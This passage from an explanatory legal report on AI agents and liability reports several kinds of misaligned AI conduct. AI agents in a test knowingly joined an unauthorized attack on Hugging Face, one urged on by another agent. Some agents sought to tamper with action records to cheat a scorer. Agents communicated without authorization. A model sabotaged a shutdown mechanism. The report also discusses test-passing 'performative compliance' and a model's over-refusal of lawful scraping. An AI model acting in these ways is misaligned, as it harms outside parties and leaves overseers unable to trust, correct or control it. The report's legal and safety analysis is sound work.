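| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Claude's 99.7% refusal rate is little evidence that it was following the law, because when told to ignore the rules, it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the 269 sites that had no ban. It seems to have reacted to the suspicious wording without checking whether the site allowed scraping. A user who wanted an agent to break the law for them could have avoided the refusal by not mentioning the rules.

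Even when Claude read the rules, it did not always follow them. It obeyed 40.1% of the bans when the researchers explicitly told it to comply, and 41.5% when they gave it links to the rules. Pasting in the full text raised this to 83.6% and also made Claude less likely to refuse when scraping was allowed. This suggests that AI agents can apply a rule fairly well when given its text, but often don't look for one or don't act on it when they find it.

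These results probably overstate how often the AI agents broke the law. A website's terms may not bind a visitor who never agreed to them, and a federal appeals court suggested in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping public pages is probably not hacking. The 180 people whom Imperial and colleagues tested obeyed the bans about as often as the AI agents did, though the people refused lawful requests much more often. Developers have since released newer models.

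Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) studied a clearer legal rule in *Copyright-Bench* by asking AI agents to choose pictures for a company's website, merchandise or investor presentation. Half of the 200 pictures came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and the other half belonged to a commercial photo library. Each free picture closely resembled a copyrighted one, so an agent could always do the job well without breaking the law. But it could tell them apart only by opening the information stored with each file.

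The AI agents often chose copyrighted pictures anyway. Given a plain request, they did so about as often as people without legal training. When Hui and colleagues told both groups to respect copyright, the AI agents were substantially more likely than the people to choose a copyrighted picture. Models that anyone can download also broke the rule more often under time pressure or when the user dismissed copyright concerns. An agent that never opened the file information could infringe by accident, but American copyright law holds people liable even for accidental infringement. A law-following AI agent would therefore have to check whether a picture was copyrighted before using it.

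AI agents may break rules because developers reward them for finishing tasks. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that agents learn to pursue whatever their developers measure and to neglect what they don't, including compliance with rules. The paper introduces a test in which completing the task conflicts with following regulations. The test records each step, so an agent can't pass just by producing a result that looks compliant.

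### Recognizing a rule and obeying it

Scraping a website is a minor matter, and an AI agent that overlooks the rules might not be willing to break them knowingly. The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because many of the AI agents knew that they were going too far. In a passage that OpenAI published, one reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and added that its instructions covered only the test's own target. It paused, but another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

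METR counted 533 AI agents active on the message board while the attack spread, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They joined because they believed it would help the group cheat on the test and were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused. In Anthropic's incidents, too, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognizing that it was real, while an unreleased research model stopped.

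None of these agents was an AI henchman in the strict sense, since no human wanted them to attack a real company. They disobeyed the people they worked for and broke rules that would have bound a human. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw that an AI agent may break the law even if its developer and user both want it to behave, because developers can't yet reliably make a model do what they intend. A statutory duty not to hack would not have stopped the attack unless training had also made the agents obey it.

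Hernandez Delgado considers the legal side of the proposal feasible, but mainly criticizes O'Keefe and colleagues for giving no technical reason to think that training an AI agent to obey the law is easier than training it to follow any other set of values. Hernandez Delgado fears "performative compliance", in which an AI agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it later, when supervision is weaker. In experiments from 2024, models changed their behavior to pass an evaluation without adopting the goal it was meant to check for. If the same happened with legal compliance, a developer could get credit in court for an agent that had learned only to look obedient.

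The Hugging Face records support the concern. METR found that at least 20% of the AI agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases it saw, the intended target was the test's automatic scorer, not people, but a regulator running 30,000 legal tests would also need an automatic scorer.

Training can also lead agents to carry behavior from tasks where it is wanted into tasks where it is not. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between AI agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company believes the behavior began because it had trained agents to work together on some tasks, and they started doing so on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

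Hernandez Delgado would therefore add other safeguards to legal duties. Researchers would build a test for AI agents that obey the law in some contexts but not in others. Developers would train agents to treat lawful conduct as part of who they are, keep monitoring them after release, and restrict what they can do. In July, blocking internet access could have stopped even agents that knew they were breaking the rules, because they needed a connection to reach Hugging Face.

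## The case for giving AI agents a legal entity of their own

An AI agent with legal duties would still own nothing, so somebody else would have to pay when it breached one. Some scholars would therefore also let AI agents run a company that holds its own money and that victims can sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026) calls this an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Argentina's government had proposed something similar by June, when the three summarized their paper in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

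An A-corp, a company run by AI agents, would have the kind of legal personhood that other companies have. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes this from the personhood of human beings. The law creates companies and can dissolve them, but it merely recognizes human beings, who exist independently of it. Letting AI agents run a company therefore doesn't require deciding whether they are conscious.

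### Which AI agent did it?

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up their home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model, sends out some cheaper Qwen agents and deals with an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because its internet connection has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

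The contractor can't sue anyone until it knows which person or company was behind that copy. Arbel and colleagues call this the problem of "thin" identity, and compare identifying the person or company to the checks banks make on new customers.

They also want the law to penalize AI agents directly, because people can't supervise every decision an agent makes. A court would then need to know which AI agents to treat as a single actor. They call this "thick" identity and illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. But if the twins want the same things, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on for both. Copies of an AI model raise the same problem, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the copies share goals.

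### How an A-corp would work

A human owner would register the A-corp and disclose their ownership. A later sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was on the public record. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its AI agents would make its decisions.

The owner would give a managing AI agent a secret digital key for issuing narrower permissions to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read the network settings but not change them, and another might be allowed to spend up to $100. A bank or shop could check a permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

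Anything done with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act. Unlike an employer, the A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its AI agents had been acting for its own purposes. A court also wouldn't have to decide whether hundreds of copies of a model were one actor or many, because they would all count as the same A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to sort themselves into groups with shared goals. An AI agent needs money and computing power to act, and an A-corp that pays damages has less of both. Its managing agent therefore has a reason to avoid torts and to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. They expect an A-corp whose manager chooses badly to run out of money and close. That may be true, but an A-corp that is good at hiding the harm it causes would survive too.

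Arbel and colleagues don't think enough people would register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first, and some customers, such as money launderers, would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to use an A-corp when dealing with the public, perhaps starting with finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, and a business that didn't might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

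### What it would add to suing the developer

In the earlier example of the dental clinics, patients have no negligence claim over their deleted records if every person involved took reasonable care, because an AI agent cannot commit a tort. If the clinics had hired an A-corp to do their billing, a patient could sue it without proving that any human had been careless, because an A-corp would be a legal person and could commit a tort itself. A court would still have to decide how much care an A-corp owes, and the patient would still have to show a kind of loss for which courts award damages.

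The patient could also sue a careless developer. Arbel and colleagues write that people who negligently create a harmful AI system could not claim as a defense that it acted through an A-corp.

The proposal would have done little for the victims of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the developers involved, and both have far more money than a new A-corp would. The registry is also designed for AI agents that must identify themselves to make a deal. An agent that breaks into a server with a stolen password has no reason to present its own credentials, though investigators might still trace it through something it had paid for, such as rented computing power.

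### An A-corp that owes more than it owns

Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability, so an owner could normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. They think this would encourage people to use A-corps, and they see little point in penalizing an owner who could not have prevented the harm. But an owner could exploit this limit by putting in very little.

Suppose an investor puts $50,000 into an A-corp that manages the cooling in a warehouse. It makes a profit of $300,000, which the investor takes out. One of its AI agents then switches off the cooling to save electricity and spoils $1 million worth of a wholesaler's medicines. The wholesaler sues the A-corp and wins, but how much it collects depends on what other rules apply:

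| Rule (invented figures) | Wholesaler collects | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability alone | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| The A-corp must always keep at least $250,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| A court makes the investor return the profits | $350,000 | $650,000 |
| The A-corp must carry $600,000 of insurance | $650,000 | $350,000 |
| A court makes the investor personally liable, and the investor can pay | $1 million | Nothing |

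Arbel and colleagues rely mainly on the last of these. American courts can "pierce the corporate veil", making an owner pay a company's debts, if the company has too little capital, if the owner has mixed its money with their own, or if the company is a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily with A-corps.

Courts are currently reluctant to hold shareholders personally liable when an underfunded company causes harm. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a shareholder in the taxi company, alleging that he owned shares in ten such companies, each with only two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that thin funding and low insurance were not enough to make him personally liable. It said that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it.

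Getting the profits back would be difficult too. Creditors can usually recover money that an owner took out of a company if the company was already insolvent or if the withdrawal left it with unreasonably little capital. The investor would argue that the A-corp was financially healthy until the medicines spoiled.

The remaining options are minimum capital and compulsory insurance, but Arbel and colleagues propose neither. They expect customers to avoid A-corps that look unable to pay, at least in high-stakes deals. But that doesn't protect strangers like the pedestrian in their own example, who don't choose which A-corp they deal with. When the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons", it also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

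Insurance would probably help victims most, because a small company can afford to insure against a loss it could never pay itself. But even without A-corps, a legislature could require the warehouse or the developer to carry insurance, as it does with drivers.

### Milei, Harari and Argentina's bill

On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would replace the country's 1972 company law and allow "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Article 14 requires such a company to state in its charter that it is automated, put the word "Automatizada" in its name, and pay out of its own assets for harm that its AI agents cause.

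President Javier Milei defended the idea in a June 3 Financial Times article, "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", according to RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026). He compared it to the creation of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* quotes him as writing that limited liability was "a precondition for their existence".

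The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. In a post of June 8 that La Nación (2026) reproduced, he accepted that such companies "could generate enormous new wealth", but warned that legal personhood would also give AI broad access to the financial, economic and political systems. AI-run companies could take people to court and donate to political campaigns, as The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) recounts. Harari also argued that human executives behave partly because they fear prison, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. An AI system has no such fear and might take more risks.

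Milei replied on June 18 in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run companies are more dangerous, their victims have a greater need for "a net worth against which I can establish claim". He also accused Harari of contradicting himself by saying both that AI cannot be punished and that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. Milei thought an AI with that much to lose would probably obey the law.

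The first argument works if the company has enough money, but the A-corp in the warehouse example had a net worth and still went bankrupt. The second is weaker. An AI agent trying to keep its company alive might obey the law, but it might also hide a violation or move the money before a victim could sue. Milei added that AI-run companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong, but those managers can also go to prison.

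Arbel and colleagues agree with Milei that penalties can work. They argue that an AI agent doesn't need to feel fear to respond to a penalty, as long as it pursues a goal and can tell that losing money would interfere with it. In their online simulation, language models change their behavior as the legal penalties change. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed.

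These results suggest that some models will act to keep themselves running, but they don't show that an AI agent would give up a profitable shortcut today to avoid a lawsuit that might come in two years, long after its task is finished. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, using computing power that OpenAI supplied, so the threat of a fine might not have deterred them. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner might take all of an A-corp's money and close it, which gives its AI agents less reason to build up savings. Damages may deter the owner more effectively, because the owner knows that the investment is at risk.

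Arbel and colleagues are more critical of the bill itself. It has no registry of keys and does not make owners disclose who they are, so a victim might not be able to find out which company's AI agents did the damage. Arbel and colleagues think this is why Harari's warning is convincing.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to expect AI-run companies to be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised concerns about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee debate stalled, then resumed on August 11 (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Later that month the government decided to amend the bill, and El Día's *Reformar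 las reformas* (2026) reported that the main change would be to the provisions on automated companies. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also provides for automated companies but includes rules on identifying a company's real owners.

### Whether more rights would follow

Law-following AI would give AI agents duties without any rights, but an A-corp needs the right to own money so that it can pay damages. Critics worry that other rights would follow.

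The US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that the government may not restrict a corporation's independent spending on elections, although corporations still can't give money directly to federal candidates. An A-corp could claim the same right to spend independently. A court might reject that claim, because the decision treated corporations as associations of citizens and no citizen would be choosing what an A-corp said. But the A-corp would have human owners, which could support its claim. If the court accepted it, Congress could not reverse the ruling with an ordinary statute.

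A broader version of this worry is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that voters could tax them, ban them from critical sectors or limit their size. This safeguard is weaker if A-corps can spend money to influence the vote.

AI agents are less likely to gain the rights of human beings this way. Alexander and colleagues regard the legal personhood of companies and that of human beings as mutually exclusive, so running a company would not give an AI agent a right to life or freedom from slavery. They worry that the law will become incoherent if it keeps treating much more humanlike AI systems as objects. People may want to marry a companion robot, for example, or leave it an inheritance.

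### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI systems, but most of their laws would not clearly prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI agents running it.

| State | Measure | Status | Would it block an A-corp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2022 | Not clearly |
| North Dakota | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since 2023 | Not clearly |
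| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood | Law since 2024 | Not clearly |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person" | Enacted in April 2026 | Not clearly |
| Ohio | H.B. 469 would deny AI personhood, property and management posts | In a House committee in April 2026 | Yes |

Tennessee shows how the two ideas can coexist. Like Wyoming, it recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, businesses that can be managed partly or entirely by software. Arbel and colleagues see these statutes as a precedent for A-corps, but they would not use the blockchains behind most such organizations, because these often hide the owners' identities. Company law can be a bigger obstacle than the personhood laws. Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

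Ohio's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would go further than the other states' laws. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from marrying and, as Strohacker explains, from holding leadership positions in any business. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed no committee report or vote as of April. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the two-year legislative session ends at the turn of the year.

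## What the first lawsuits and investigations show

A-corps and legal duties for AI agents would need new statutes. Anyone who sues an AI company today has to use the law as it stands, and four lawsuits filed in 2026 ask courts to use it to change how AI companies work:

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendants | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance |
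| September 29 | LASST, a nonprofit | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on California's computer crime law |
| November 12 | Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Unfair competition |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Public nuisance, unfair competition |

None of these plaintiffs is a company whose computers an AI agent broke into. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is liable for such a break-in.

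### A nonprofit's claim under California's computer crime law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), based in New York, was the first to sue over the attack on Hugging Face. It accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's main law against hacking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Section 502 forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission", or causing such access. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used Hugging Face's data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code such as viruses.

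Victims can sue under section 502 only if they own or lease the computer or data involved. LASST doesn't, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. California's courts read "unlawful" to include a violation of almost any other law, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of section 502 without owning the hacked computer.

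LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Under California's Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the facts that make the act a crime, even if they don't know it is illegal. OpenAI says nobody at the company knew about the attack until a week after it ended. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

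In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if it believed a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness was not enough. A California court applying a California statute could use a different test, but it would probably consider this one.

Suppose a man forgets to shut his gate and his dog digs up the neighbor's garden. He is careless, but he has not knowingly sent the dog there. If he saw the dog do this yesterday and left the gate open again today, he is probably reckless. He is willfully blind only if he suspects that the dog is in the garden and draws the curtains to avoid seeing it.

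OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7, after AI agents had taken over an internal service, looks most like repeated carelessness. LASST would need more than that, such as a message in which a manager refused an engineer's suggestion to check whether the agents were attacking outside companies. No such message is public, but LASST could demand internal messages and question employees under oath if the case survives OpenAI's first attempts to have it dismissed.

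LASST also alleges that the AI agents themselves acted knowingly. METR's investigation supports this in an everyday sense, since many agents wrote that the attack was unauthorized. If the agents had been employees, their knowledge would probably have counted as OpenAI's, because the law normally attributes what employees learn at work to their company. But the law treats an AI agent as a tool, which has no knowledge to attribute. To accept LASST's allegation, a court would have to change that rule or decide that the statute already does.

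### The defense that the AI acted on its own

LASST relies on AB 316, the California law (Civil Code section 1714.46) that stops defendants from blaming their AI's autonomy. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST holds OpenAI responsible for what the AI agents did because OpenAI both built them and put them to work.

That conclusion goes further than the statute, which removes one defense but does not make developers liable for everything their AI agents do. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could argue, for example, that whoever leaked the Hugging Face logins is partly to blame.

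The two sides will probably disagree about whether "none of our staff knew" counts as the defense that section 1714.46 forbids. OpenAI could argue that the statement only denies something LASST has to prove and doesn't claim that the AI acted autonomously. LASST could answer that staff didn't know only because the AI agents were acting autonomously, so this amounts to the forbidden defense. OpenAI seems to have the better argument, because a rule against one defense doesn't normally relieve the plaintiff of proving its case. If a court agreed, the section would help plaintiffs most in negligence cases, where they don't have to prove that anyone knew about the attack.

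LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices are unfair because other people have to pay for the results, a claim that does not depend on knowledge. As evidence, it cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organizations to make cyber defense "an immediate leadership priority". One of the tests California courts use for unfairness weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. A judge using that test would consider much the same evidence as in a negligence case, including how much a better sandbox would have cost. Judges decide unfairness claims without a jury.

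### Whether LASST has standing

A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. LASST alleges in its complaint that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, other organizations and the public about the attack. LASST had given three such briefings.

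In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that lost staff time can be enough for an organization to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors from its network for sending patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding. The court accepted that paid staff time has value. But the organization must be responding to a threat to a mission it already had, and time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

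LASST's claim resembles the medical association's but is weaker. The association was helping its own members deal with a policy aimed at them, while LASST was informing the public about an attack on someone else. LASST is also a group of lawyers that brings lawsuits, so OpenAI will want to know how many of those hours were preparation for this lawsuit. The briefings to regulators are probably LASST's best evidence, because they would have served a purpose even if it had never sued.

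Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization can't gain standing merely by spending money to study and oppose what a defendant does. LASST sued in a state court, where that rule does not apply.

### The order LASST wants

LASST is asking for an injunction, a court order that a company must obey or risk punishment for contempt. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, or causing such access, directly or through AI agents. LASST is not asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not allow it to recover.

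The word "knowingly" is a problem here too. If OpenAI is right that nobody knew about the attack, this part of the order would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI would not have been violating the order. An order to keep hacking tests off the internet, or to stop them after an AI agent takes over an internal system, would be more useful. But a judge would then have to decide which precautions work and keep them up to date. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes that an injunction would lead OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models.

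OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and points out that it has taken precautions since the attack. Those precautions matter because courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm. LASST responds by citing other break-ins that became public after July, Constantin reports, including an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software. That attack happened in May, however, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare site in June. These incidents make the July attack look less like an accident, but because they came before it, they can't show that OpenAI's later precautions have failed.

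### California's public nuisance claim

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has standing because state law authorizes the attorney general to sue on the public's behalf. His suit against OpenAI also doesn't depend on anyone having knowingly hacked Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack.

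The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, removed their safeguards, missed or ignored signs of escape, and broke its internal policies. OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear how serious most of those cases were, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details.

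Bonta's first claim is public nuisance, an old basis for suing over conduct that harms a whole community, such as filling a town with factory smoke. California requires the interference to be substantial and unreasonable and to affect a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The press release announcing the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

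The most useful precedent for Bonta is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017). Decades earlier, three companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. A California appeals court held them liable for creating a public nuisance and required them to pay into a fund to clean up the paint. Residents did not have to prove which company's paint was on their walls. Bonta's complaint similarly stresses what OpenAI knew about its models.

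Lead paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas most of the harm Bonta describes might never happen, and the attack that did happen is over. Courts can act against a danger before it causes injury, as they have with explosives stored near homes. The state would need to persuade a judge that OpenAI's present tests are dangerous enough to treat similarly.

Some courts also distrust the theory because almost any widespread risk can look like a nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could cite that case, though it would not bind a California judge and OpenAI had not sold the research model that drove the attack.

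### What OpenAI told the public

The second claim is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta only has to show that these statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on them or lost money because of them.

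This might be the state's easiest claim to prove, because the main evidence would be what OpenAI promised and what it did. Nobody would have to explain why an AI agent behaved as it did. A judge might dismiss a phrase like "robust monitoring" as vague corporate praise, but a statement that someone always watches the tests is much easier to check against the record.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, any profits OpenAI made from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how the judge counted violations. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. If a misleading web page had reached a million Californians and the judge counted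 each visit, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

Judges sometimes count each communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation. Claiming OpenAI's profits would be harder, because the July test earned no money directly. The state would have to connect OpenAI's misleading statements to sales of its products.

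OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first point is about fairness and isn't much of a legal defense. It may even help the state, since OpenAI could foresee a danger that every major lab has identified.

### Florida, other states and the Federal Trade Commission

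Florida sued OpenAI six weeks before the attack, and its complaint is mainly about ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, names Altman personally, and seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Of the four suits, only Florida's includes separate claims for negligence and strict liability, so it could test those theories in court before the others do.

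On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A judge deciding such a request considers whether the state will probably win, whether waiting for a trial would cause harm that money can't repair, and whether the order would serve the public. Uthmeier will also need to explain how an order about developing new models follows from a case about a chatbot already on sale. At least seven other states are suing OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT, according to Boone. Those cases include physical injuries and suicides, which are much easier to address under negligence law than a hacked company's financial losses.

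Other states have investigated without suing. In early August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", as quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, said they wanted OpenAI to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could run them safely. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop the tests, but if OpenAI deleted records after receiving it, a judge could later punish the company for destroying evidence.

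The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed on August 24 with a subpoena, a legal demand for information that a court can enforce. California sent one in September, and says in its complaint that OpenAI's response was little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency treat a hotel chain's poor computer security as unfair after hackers stole guests' payment details.

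The FTC might persuade a court that the rule it applied to Wyndham, which failed to keep hackers out, also covers OpenAI's failure to contain its own AI agents. It would also have to show that this failure caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, which is harder when the main victim was a company. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this rule, but it can order the company to change its practices and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

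### The suit against five developers

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have asked a California court for a much broader order. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they and their lawyers, who include LASST's founder, argue that the leading developers have no reliable way to control their models and must stop.

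The complaint lists harms caused by several companies' AI agents. One tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false report about an unsolved murder. The complaint also relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. In November, for instance, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

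Warnings like these are good evidence that the companies foresaw the danger, but weaker evidence that building the models is unlawful, because a risky business can be legal. The plaintiffs will also face the same standing question as LASST. And a California judge can decline to hear an unfair competition case that would require the court to act as a regulator. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court did this in a dispute over nursing-home staffing, because a state agency was better placed to handle it. Deciding whether five companies may keep developing AI is a far bigger task than overseeing nursing-home staffing, though the plaintiffs could reply that no agency has the power to make that decision.

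### Why the federal hacking law is hard to use

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not cover these cases, because it generally requires deliberate access, and nothing made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI intended the AI agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Even when the Act punishes accidental damage to a computer, it requires that the hacker accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization.

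Section 1030(g), the part of the Act that lets victims sue, has barred claims "for the negligent design or manufacture" of software since 2001. This protects companies whose products hackers exploit. For instance, Hugging Face could not use the Act to sue JFrog merely because flaws in JFrog's program helped the AI agents escape.

OpenAI might argue that the exclusion in section 1030(g) also protects it, because a badly trained model is negligently designed software. Hugging Face could reasonably answer that its complaint was about how OpenAI ran the test, not how it designed the model. Hugging Face would still have to prove intentional access. The exclusion would matter more if Congress changed the intent requirement but not section 1030(g).

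California's law is somewhat easier for a hacked company to use:

| | Federal law | California's section 502 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind for a break-in | Intentional access | Knowing access, or knowingly causing access |
| Who can sue | Anyone with damage or loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year | The owner or lessee of the computer or data |
| Cost of investigating the break-in | Recoverable | Recoverable |
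| Negligently designed software | Excluded | No similar exclusion |
| Deadline for suing | Two years | Three years |

### The victims who have not sued

Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, and suggested "structural reasons" for that. Without Hugging Face as a plaintiff, none of the present cases will determine how much a developer owes a company that its AI agents have hacked. If California wins, OpenAI will have to pay the state or change its practices, but Hugging Face will probably receive nothing.

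The suits over the attack also avoid an ordinary negligence claim, and so avoid the economic loss rule. That is sensible for plaintiffs who were not hacked, but it means neither suit will test whether a developer's duty of care covers a stranger's cleanup costs. A victory for Bonta could still help later victims by revealing evidence of what OpenAI knew.

Hugging Face could still sue under section 502, which covers the cost of checking its systems for damage. The economic loss rule would not block this claim, because the statute itself provides for that payment. But Hugging Face, like LASST, would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It might also bring a public nuisance claim, which California allows private parties to do if they suffered a special injury different from the public's.

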